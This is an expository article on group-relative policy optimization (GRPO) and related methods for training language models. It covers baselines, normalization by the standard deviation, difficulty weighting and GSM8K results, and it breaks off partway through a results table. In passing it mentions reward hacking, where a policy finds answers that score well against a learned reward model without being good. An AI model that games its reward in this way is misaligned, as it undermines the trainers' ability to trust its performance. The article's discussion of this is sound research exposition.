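# What models learn when rewards are normalized within sampled groups

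## How a model is trained from groups of its own answers

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains a large language model by comparing its answers to the same question. A trainer puts each question to the model several times, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that answers scoring above their group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used a year later for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO and its variants are now standard tools for training models in mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the result.

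The method compares the answers in a group by subtracting the group's mean score from each answer's score, then dividing by the spread of the scores. Most disputes about the method concern this calculation, because it determines how strongly the model learns from each question and each answer.

### The training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the trainer draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, which changes these probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters.

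A training step begins with a batch of questions. For each question, the trainer samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them, and turns the scores into signed weights called advantages. It then uses the advantages to update the model's parameters. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at once and split them into 16 such batches, so the later batches came from a slightly outdated copy of the model, which matters for clipping, discussed below.

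The scores, or rewards, come from either a checker or a reward model. A checker can score answers to problems that have a correct answer. DeepSeek's checker compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer and returned 1 or 0, and for programming problems it ran tests. Answers that kept the requested format received a further reward. Open-ended requests have no correct answer to check against, so DeepSeek used reward models, which are separate neural networks that learn to score answers from examples of better and worse ones. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning problems because it had observed that long training against them leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good.

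Rewards can be binary, like a checker's verdict of right or wrong, or graded, like a reward model's score, which can take many values. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question and scored them with a reward model, but most of the later analysis assumes binary rewards.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

The aim is to raise the expected reward: the average score of the model's answers over all questions and all the answers it might give. Nobody can differentiate a checker, and sampling a token is a discrete event, so the trainer cannot trace the reward back through the answer to the parameters. The policy gradient avoids the problem:

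$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ a sampled answer and $R$ its reward. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, called the answer's score, is the direction in parameter space that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. If we sample answers and push each one up in proportion to its reward, the average of these pushes points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The plain form of this procedure, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

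With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE pushes up every correct answer and ignores every wrong one. On average that is enough, since probabilities sum to one and raising some answers lowers the rest. From a handful of samples, however, the estimate is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward before multiplying. This leaves the expected update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer it applies to. The proof, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, carry out token by token, takes one line for a whole answer:

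$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient, and the baseline's contribution averages out to nothing.

A toy case shows how a baseline reduces noise. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a single parameter (the log-odds of the right one) controls the choice. The score is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one, where $p$ is the success rate, the probability that the current model answers correctly. At $p=0.5$ the true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, a single sample estimates it as 0.5 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a baseline of 0.5, the estimate is 0.25 either way, so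 it has no noise.

The proof guarantees only that subtracting a baseline leaves the average estimate unchanged, and the variance can still rise. At $p=0.9$ in the same toy example, subtracting the mean reward of 0.9 raises the variance of a single-sample estimate from 0.0009 to 0.058, because the rare wrong answer now produces a very large update. The mean reward is a convenient baseline and usually a good one, but not necessarily the best.

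### Why a group mean replaced the value model

Before 2024, the baseline usually came from a trained model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), was the standard algorithm for tuning language models on human preferences. It was used with a value model (or critic), a second network that takes a partly written answer and predicts the reward still to come. A token's advantage is roughly the reward that followed minus the value model's prediction.

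Using a value model takes a lot of memory and computation because it is typically about as large as the policy. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) counted up to four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the value model and the reward model. The value model is also hard to train well. *DeepSeekMath* pointed out that usually only the last token of an answer receives a reward, while the value model has to be accurate at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* added that long reasoning makes this harder, because a model that revises as it goes may contradict what it wrote earlier, so the opening of an answer is poor evidence about its final reward.

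Both 2024 papers dropped the value model and used the other answers to the same question instead. If the trainer samples several answers anyway, their average reward estimates how well the model does on that question, so no second network has to learn that estimate.

The main reasons to use the group mean instead of a value model are that it saves memory, computation and tuning, since a well-tuned PPO performs roughly as well as GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default setting of $\lambda$, which controls how far the advantage relies on the value model's predictions instead of the reward actually received. PPO came close to GRPO when $\lambda$ was raised from 0.95 to 1, which removes that reliance and leaves the value model as only a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues similarly found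 that, in preference tuning, reward fell as they relied more on the value model's predictions. DeepSeek's results made GRPO popular. Its R1-Zero model, trained with GRPO and no worked solutions from humans, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

### Leaving one answer out

The group mean does not quite meet the condition in the proof. It includes the reward of the very answer from which the trainer subtracts it, so it does depend on that answer. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took over from a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling, meets the condition exactly. The baseline for answer $i$ is the mean reward of the other $G-1$ answers:

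$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The trainer samples the answers independently, so $b_i$ does not depend on answer $i$, and the expected update is the true policy gradient. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists RLOO as an unbiased estimator.

The two baselines turn out to differ only by a constant factor. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the short derivation. The rewards in a group sum to $r_i+(G-1)b_i$, so the group mean is $\mu=\frac{1}{G}\big(r_i+(G-1)b_i\big)$, and therefore

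$$r_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

Subtracting the full group mean shrinks every advantage to $(G-1)/G$ of its RLOO value, or 7/8 for groups of eight and 15/16 for groups of sixteen. If all groups are the same size, this factor is the same for every answer to every question. Including an answer's own reward in the mean therefore only changes the step size, which a slightly larger learning rate (the number that scales each parameter update) can undo. In verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, the code for RLOO multiplies the mean-centred advantage by $G/(G-1)$. Dividing by the spread scales advantages by a factor that differs from group to group, so a single change to the learning rate can't undo it.

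### The full GRPO objective

For a question $q$ with sampled answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$ and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, *DeepSeekMath* maximizes the following quantity, averaged over questions and groups:

$$\frac1G\sum_i\Big(\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t\ell_{i,t}\Big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\Big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{clip}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{clip}}\big)A_i\Big]$$

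$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{P^{\text{new}}_{i,t}}{P^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in answer $i$, $|o_i|$ is the length of that answer in tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Given the question and the tokens before it, the current model assigns token $t$ the probability $P^{\text{new}}_{i,t}$, and the copy of the model that produced the answers assigned it $P^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage $A_i$, so a brilliant step and a useless one in the same correct solution receive the same credit. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring individual steps.)

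Subtracting the mean, the baseline just described, makes the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the update always favours some answers at the expense of others.

Dividing by $\sigma$ puts the advantages of every mixed group on a common scale, which gives more relative weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. Implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero (verl uses $10^{-6}$). With binary rewards, this constant has practically no effect, because $\sigma$ is far larger than $\varepsilon$ unless all the answers in a group score the same, in which case the numerator is zero and so is every advantage. Papers tend to use $\varepsilon$ for the width of the clipping range as well, an unrelated quantity.

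The factor $1/|o_i|$ divides the sum over an answer's tokens by the answer's length, so each token in a long answer gets less weight than each token in a short one.

Clipping comes from PPO and limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. With a clipping width of 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once a token's ratio exceeds 1.2, so its gradient there is zero. With a negative advantage, the gradient is zero once the ratio drops below 0.8. Changes in the wrong direction are not clipped, so training can still correct them.

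Clipping is mostly unimportant to what a model learns from the group comparison. On the first update after sampling, the old and new models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, note that the clipped estimator then reduces to the ordinary policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling, so its clipping should never have taken effect. Even with more updates, clipping may rarely take effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found it active less than 5% of the time on average, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training stage with the clipping width set to 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before the limit applies.

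The last term, $\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. It is not part of the group comparison, and many recent recipes omit it. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits it to encourage exploration. Liu and colleagues omit it because its main purpose is to keep the policy where a learned reward model is still accurate, which is not a concern when a rule-based checker provides the rewards.

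"GRPO" refers to more than one formula. The version printed in *DeepSeek-R1* compares probabilities of whole answers and does not divide by length. Liu and colleagues remove both the division by $\sigma$ and the division by length, and call the result Dr. GRPO. verl has an option to turn off the division by $\sigma$, and the *TRL documentation* describes one in Hugging Face's TRL, another widely used training library.

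### A group of eight

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and one answer is correct. The mean reward is $1/8=0.125$. For binary rewards with $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{7}/8\approx0.331$. The correct answer gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331\approx+2.65$, and each of the seven wrong ones gets $-0.125/0.331\approx-0.38$. Training therefore pushes the model toward the correct answer seven times as strongly as it pushes it away from each wrong one, and the eight advantages sum to zero.

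Now let four of the eight be correct. The mean is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$.

| | One of eight correct | Four of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| σ | 0.331 | 0.5 |
| RLOO advantage (correct / wrong) | +1 / −0.143 | +0.571 / −0.571 |
| Mean-centred advantage (correct / wrong) | +0.875 / −0.125 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| GRPO advantage (correct / wrong) | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1 / −1 |

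Going from RLOO to mean-centring multiplies every entry in both columns by 7/8. Going from mean-centring to GRPO multiplies the left column by about 3.02 and the right column by 2. This second change alters how much one question counts relative to the other, so adjusting the learning rate can't undo it.

Real code may give slightly smaller advantages than these figures. The formula above divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$ before taking the root, but some software divides by $G-1$, the usual correction when estimating a spread from a sample. PyTorch, the programming library on which verl runs, uses $G-1$ by default. So does the worked example in Yamani's *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, where four correct answers out of eight give a standard deviation of 0.53 and advantages of ±0.94. With one correct answer out of eight, dividing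 by $G-1$ gives advantages of about +2.47 and −0.35. At a fixed group size the two conventions differ by a constant factor, $\sqrt{8/7}\approx1.07$ for groups of eight, so this choice too changes only the step size.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Papers on GRPO often call it biased, and they do not all mean the same thing.

In the strictest sense, an estimator is biased if its average over many samples points in a different direction from the policy gradient, which is the gradient of expected reward. Bereket and Leskovec classify RLOO and the form of PPO they consider as unbiased, mean-centring without division as proportional to an unbiased estimate, and GRPO as biased. Liu and colleagues use the word similarly when they describe a difficulty bias from dividing by $\sigma$ and a length bias from dividing by $|o_i|$. A biased update is not necessarily a mistake, because it may follow another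 objective that a trainer would be happy with.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines estimation error in a finite group. The group mean is an estimate of the success rate $p$, and the paper states that it is right on average over all groups. But a group in which every answer fails or every answer succeeds produces no update, and among the remaining groups the mean is off in a predictable direction. For a question with $p=0.05$ and groups of eight, about 66% of groups contain no correct answer. Any group that produces an update has a mean of at least 0.125, so a correct answer gets a mean-centred advantage of at most 0.875, when the exact value would be 0.95. This bias is compatible with plain mean-centring giving an unbiased gradient up to a constant, because the gradient result averages over all groups, including those the bias calculation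 leaves out.

The word can also describe a systematic tendency in the trained model, such as overconfidence or needlessly long wrong answers. For example, Bereket and Leskovec found that a model trained with GRPO to forecast the outcomes of gene experiments gave probabilities much too close to 0% or 100%, and that removing the division by $\sigma$ fixed this. Researchers can use a formula to decide where to look for such a tendency, but they need an experiment to establish it.

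Gradient bias does not always have a noticeable effect on the trained model. Clipping departs from the policy gradient whenever it takes effect, yet in a small synthetic version of the forecasting task, Bereket and Leskovec obtained nearly identical calibration with one update per batch and with ten, even with a clipping width as narrow as 0.001. A model's faults can also come from the reward rather than the advantage formula. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. An exact policy gradient would have increased the flawed reward just as readily.

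## How dividing by the standard deviation shifts effort between easy and hard questions

Dividing by σ enlarges advantages more in a lopsided group than in an evenly split one, as in the earlier example of the group of eight, so lopsided groups gain influence. For binary rewards, simple algebra gives the exact gain, which is smaller than some descriptions of GRPO suggest.

### One question's update

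Suppose $k$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct, with at least one correct and one wrong. Write $s_i$ for the score of answer $i$ (the gradient of its log-probability), and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ for the averages of these scores over the correct and the wrong answers. The question contributes the average of $A_is_i$ to the update. The group mean is $\mu=k/G$, so every correct answer has the advantage $(1-\mu)/\sigma$ and every wrong one has $-\mu/\sigma$. Correct answers make up a fraction $\mu$ of the group, which gives

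$$g=\frac1G\sum_i A_is_i=\mu\,\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_+-(1-\mu)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_-=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

For binary rewards $\mu(1-\mu)$ equals $\sigma^2$, so one factor of σ cancels:

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division nothing cancels, and the update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$.

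The difference $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ contrasts correct answers with wrong ones and sets the direction of the update. The two rules differ only in the number that multiplies it. The identity is exact for any model and group size, as long as the answers come from the current model and we ignore the KL penalty.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gave both forms of the result before it was named. Earlier still, *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derived the form that averages over all possible answers instead of one sampled group. Its derivation keeps GRPO's division by answer length, which changes the contrast but not the coefficient in front of it.

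### Evenly split groups still count most

The coefficient is largest when half the answers are correct, whether or not the trainer divides by the standard deviation. The table below gives the values for groups of eight. It stops at four correct answers because five, six and seven give the same values as three, two and one.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Coefficient with division (σ) | Relative to an even split | Coefficient without division (σ²) | Relative to an even split |
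|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.66 | 0.109 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.87 | 0.188 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.484 | 0.97 | 0.234 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 | 1 |

If the trainer divides by σ, a question with one correct answer among eight samples gets 0.66 times the coefficient of an evenly split question. Without the division, it gets 0.44 times. Dividing by σ therefore narrows the gap, but the evenly split question still gets the larger coefficient.

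GRPO's total push toward correct answers is larger when a group of eight splits evenly than when only one answer is correct. In the lopsided group, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, but the other seven have advantages of only 0.38 in size, compared with 1 for every answer in an even split. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that the fraction of correct answers times their advantage equals the standard deviation σ, as does the fraction of wrong answers times the size of theirs. The total push toward the correct side is therefore $\tfrac18\times2.65\approx0.33$ in the lopsided group and $\tfrac12\times1=0.5$ in the even one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that GRPO's formula "shouts loudest" about questions that are almost decided and gives contested ones very little weight, but this describes only the advantage of the rare answer in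 a lopsided group.

The coefficients alone determine the relative sizes of the updates only if the contrasts are equally long. They are in the one-parameter question from the discussion of baselines, because the two scores, $1-p$ and $-p$, always differ by 1. In a language model, the contrast also contains noise, and a lopsided group has more of it because one side of the contrast may be a single answer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that standardized advantages always have a mean square of 1. If the scores of different answers were unrelated vectors of the same length, the noise in a GRPO update would therefore be equally large for every mixed group. In a large model, a lopsided group's update can thus be about as long as an even group's, but less of it points in a useful direction.

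### The objective behind the average update

A single group says little about what the model will learn over thousands of steps. For that we need the average update over all the groups the model might produce. Start with the average score of a correct answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{correct}]=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}$$

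The same step for wrong answers gives $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$, since their probabilities sum to $1-p$. The average contrast in a mixed group is the difference between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar s_+-\bar s_-]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}+\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}$$

Without the division, the coefficient $\sigma^2$ averages $\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ cancels, which leaves $\nabla_\theta p$ times a constant. Training therefore optimizes the success rate itself, as the unbiasedness of RLOO already implied.

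With the division, σ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the group grows, and the average update approaches

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

So with large groups, GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over questions instead of the average of $p$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues published this result in October 2025, and Davis and Recht published it independently the same month in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

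The derivative of the new objective with respect to the success rate $p$ is the difficulty weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It measures how much the objective increases for a small rise in $p$. The weight is 2 for a question the model answers correctly half the time and about 4.6 at success rates of 5% or 95%. Going from 5% to 15% correct on one question raises the objective by 0.34, while going from 45% to 55% raises it by 0.20. Without the division, both improvements would raise the objective by the same amount.

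Statisticians have long used the arcsine of a square root to even out variance. The observed fraction of successes in $G$ trials has variance $p(1-p)/G$, which depends on the success probability $p$, but twice the arcsine of the fraction's square root has variance close to $1/G$ whatever $p$ is. Dividing by σ similarly evens out the noise between questions, but it also gives questions of different difficulty unequal weights.

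### Two opposite complaints called "difficulty bias"

Liu and colleagues coined the term "difficulty bias" to mean that dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight. Li and colleagues use it to mean the opposite, that GRPO gives those questions too little weight. Both groups' algebra is correct, but they measure progress in different units.

The average contrast, $\nabla_\theta p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, is the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In log-odds, going from 1% to 2% correct is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. Weighting the contrast therefore weights a rise in log-odds, whereas Liu and colleagues consider the weight on a rise in the success rate.

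| Rule | Weight on a small rise in success rate | Weight on a small rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred advantage | 1 | $p(1-p)$ |
| GRPO, large groups | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |

GRPO favours very easy and very hard questions when its effect is measured in success rate, while mean-centring alone, as in Dr. GRPO, treats all questions equally. In log-odds, both rules favour questions of middling difficulty, and mean-centring does so more strongly. Li and colleagues describe Dr. GRPO's weight of $p(1-p)$ as a partial improvement on GRPO's. Its curve is flatter in absolute terms, but only the ratios between questions matter, because the learning rate can compensate for overall scale. At a success rate of $p=0.1$, the GRPO weight is 60% of its peak and the Dr. GRPO weight is 36%, so by the standard Li and colleagues set, removing the division makes the imbalance between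 questions worse.

Their argument for more weight at the extremes is intuitive. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the trainer should make the most of that success. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the coefficient, so that every mixed group's contrast counted equally. The share of questions the model always answered correctly rose faster than under GRPO, and the share it never answered correctly was lower. This supports giving the extremes more weight than GRPO does, but the experiment did not compare GRPO with mean-centring.

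### Small groups mute the effect

The difficulty weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Real runs don't produce such extreme weights, because a small group cannot show a success rate of one in a thousand. In a group of eight with both correct and incorrect answers, the smallest possible fraction of correct answers is 1/8.

Bay and Yearick measure how far a finite group falls short of the limit. Their gradient fidelity is the average of σ over all possible groups, counting unanimous groups as zero, divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p=0.5$, groups of eight reach 93% of the large-group update. At $p=0.05$ they reach only 54%, mostly because so many of those groups contain no correct answer. When the shortfall is small, its size is roughly

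$$\frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}$$

which means that a question with a 5% success rate needs a group about five times as large as an evenly split question for the same fidelity. The approximation is too optimistic for small groups at the extremes, where it predicts 67% instead of 54%.

Low fidelity here means that GRPO is closer to weighting questions equally. In the table below, the middle columns show the weight GRPO gives to a small rise in success rate, relative to the same rise at $p=0.5$. The figures for groups of eight come from the exact average of σ, divided by $p(1-p)$. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, every entry in those columns would be 1 at any group size.

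| Success rate | Relative weight, groups of 8 | Relative weight, large-group limit | Group size for 95% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 30% | 1.06 | 1.09 | 14 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.67 | 36 |
| 5% | 1.33 | 2.29 | 69 |

However small the success rate gets, the relative weight for groups of eight never exceeds 1.43. There is a similar cap for individual groups. The division multiplies a group's advantages by $1/\sigma$, which is largest when one answer differs from all the others and smallest at an even split. The ratio between those extremes is

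$$\frac{G}{2\sqrt{G-1}}$$

or about 1.51 for groups of eight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommender systems, derives the same figure and calls the division harmless for binary rewards at this group size. The cap rises to 2.07 for groups of 16 and to 4.03 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, so "harmless" does not carry over to larger groups.

Davis and Recht show that, for any finite group size, GRPO's average update is the exact gradient of an increasing function of the success rate. They write this function as a sum of incomplete beta functions. It approaches the arcsine form as the group grows, and it also depends on the small constant ε in GRPO's denominator. ε is usually tiny, but if it were large compared with σ, the denominator would be nearly the same for every group and the objective would be close to the plain success rate.

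### Real difficulty data and a simulated run

How much the weighting matters depends on how many easy and hard questions the training set contains. Bay and Yearick took their distribution of question difficulty from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. For each problem, Big-Math gives the fraction of 64 attempts that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, got right. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on all 64 for 7.2%.

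Suppose each problem is weighted by its large-group coefficient, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with division by the standard deviation and $p(1-p)$ without it, where $p$ is the problem's success rate. The division then raises the share of the total weight on problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%, and lowers the share on problems between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%. These figures depend on the contrast having the same length for every problem, which is true of one-parameter questions but only an assumption for Llama.

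The change is much smaller for groups of eight, a common size. In a simulation with this group size, the extreme questions received 14.3% of the gradient without the division and 17.0% with it, so the division moved less than 3% of the total gradient. The share without the division should not depend on group size, because the average of $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$ times the same constant for every question. The difference between 13.9% and 14.3% must therefore come from something else in the simulation, perhaps the particular questions sampled.

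Bay and Yearick's simulation used 6,000 artificial questions and no language model. Each question had its own parameter, which set its success rate, and the starting rates came from Big-Math. They trained all the questions for 150 steps with groups of eight. The quarter of the questions that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it.

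Part of that gap may have nothing to do with difficulty. Since σ is at most 0.5, $\sigma^2$ is at most half of σ, so at equal learning rates the undivided rule takes smaller steps on every question. Comparing ratios of training times avoids this problem. In the large-group limit, a one-parameter question that starts at 5% takes 3.6 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 25% if the trainer divides by σ, and 5.1 times as long otherwise. These ratios don't depend on the learning rate, so dividing by σ does help hard questions catch up.

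A simulation of this kind cannot show whether the extra effort on hard questions worsens performance elsewhere. Its artificial questions share no parameters, so progress on one never affects another, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all questions.

### The case against unequal weights

If the goal is for the model to answer as many questions correctly as possible, one objection to GRPO is that it optimizes something else. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that dividing by the standard deviation rescales each question's update by a factor that depends on the current model and the answers it sampled, so the expected update generally differs from the gradient of expected reward.

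The difference matters when a change to the parameters helps on one question and hurts on another. Suppose a change would raise the success rate on one question from 50% to 53% and lower it on another from 5% to 3%. The average success rate would go up, but with large groups GRPO would push the parameters the other way, because the weighted gain is roughly $3\times2=6$ and the weighted loss is more than $2\times4.6=9.2$ (in hundredths). With groups of eight, the weights are about 1.86 and 2.47, so the gain narrowly outweighs the loss and GRPO pushes the parameters toward the change. In small groups, therefore, the division changes the outcome only when the gain and loss in success rate are quite close.

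*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* also points out that dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards on a question. The paper's own method uses such a factor to control how strongly the model learns from each question. Under GRPO the factor has no effect, because it multiplies both the centred rewards and their standard deviation. Doubling the reward for especially important questions would fail for the same reason. The paper therefore subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

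Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of objective deserves so much argument. They see no reason to prefer any other rescaling to the plain success rate $p$, but they also see little harm in using one. If the training set held a single question, maximizing $p$ and maximizing $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ would be the same problem. A model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly would maximize both objectives. They compare the dispute to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually give similar results with enough data.

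That reasoning is sound for a model that can learn to answer every question correctly. Actual runs have a limited number of steps, use the same parameters for all questions, and stop long before every question is solved. The final model therefore depends on which questions it improves on first, and Davis and Recht accept that the rescaling may change the course of optimization.

### The case for an adaptive step size

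The best-developed argument for dividing by the standard deviation, σ, is that it speeds up training. Gradient ascent follows the slope at the current point, and curvature measures how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. Long steps can overshoot where curvature is high, but the trainer can safely take longer steps where it is low. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that σ is a rough guide to the curvature of each question's success rate, so dividing by it gives each question a suitable step size.

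Their starting point is a bound on the second derivatives of the success rate:

$$\|\nabla^2 p\|\le 4X_{\max}^2\,p(1-p)$$

Here $X_{\max}$ is a constant that depends on how the model represents questions and answers. For a question the model almost always or almost never gets right, $p(1-p)$ is small and the slope hardly changes, so a longer step is safe.

This bound would justify dividing by $\sigma^2$ if the curvature stayed constant during a step, but a step changes $p$ and with it the curvature. Ge and colleagues therefore bound the curvature over the whole region a GRPO step can cover, whose radius is proportional to $\sigma$. Within that region, the curvature is at most $\tfrac52X_{\max}^2\,\sigma$, which matches division by $\sigma$.

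The bound on the curvature can exceed the actual curvature. For a one-parameter question, the second derivative of the success rate is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero at $p=0.5$. This is where the bound is largest and where GRPO gives the slope its smallest multiplier. Because the bound allows for the worst case, the resulting step may be shorter than necessary.

From these bounds, Ge and colleagues derive guarantees on how fast the gradient shrinks during training. The bound for GRPO is the bound for the undivided rule multiplied by $\tfrac52$ times the average of σ over training. GRPO therefore has the better guarantee whenever σ averages less than 0.4, which is not a demanding condition because σ never exceeds 0.5. Despite a better guarantee, GRPO may still be slower than the undivided rule in a particular run. The gradient of $p$ also vanishes when the model almost never answers correctly,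 so a shrinking gradient does not prove that training has succeeded.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each question has exactly one correct answer.
- The trainer knows the exact gradient for each question, so there is no sampling noise.
- The model is log-linear: every complete answer has a fixed list of features, and training only adjusts the weights on those features.
- The features of different questions are orthogonal, meaning that an update on one question leaves the success rates on all the others unchanged.

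The last assumption matters most for the dispute over difficulty weights. If questions never interact, they cannot compete, and giving one a larger weight only makes the model improve on it sooner. The objection about expected reward then does not apply, because there is no trade-off between questions. The defence and the objection therefore describe different situations, and which one a real training run resembles is an empirical question.

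Ge and colleagues checked how closely their assumptions hold in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They compared its internal representations of 1,000 pairs of questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The average cosine similarity was 0.088 in absolute value, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means parallel, and over 90% of pairs were below 0.15, so the questions interact little early in training. Later, the standard deviation of the similarities between their gradients roughly doubles, from 0.066 to 0.130.

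The link between σ and curvature has weaker support. The team approximated curvature with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters. Its correlation with a question's reward variance was 0.34 when both were measured at the same point in training and about zero when they were measured at different points. Even the 0.34 correlation is modest, since reward variance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in Fisher information.

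### The GSM8K results

Ge and colleagues then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of eight, using another model to sort the problems into 4,695 easy and 1,909 hard ones. They compared three rules: dividing by each group's σ, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing. All three used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the tuning did not favour GRPO. The table gives final accuracy in percent after 500 steps, with the standard deviation over three runs. The last column covers easier problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions.

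| Rule | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group σ | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
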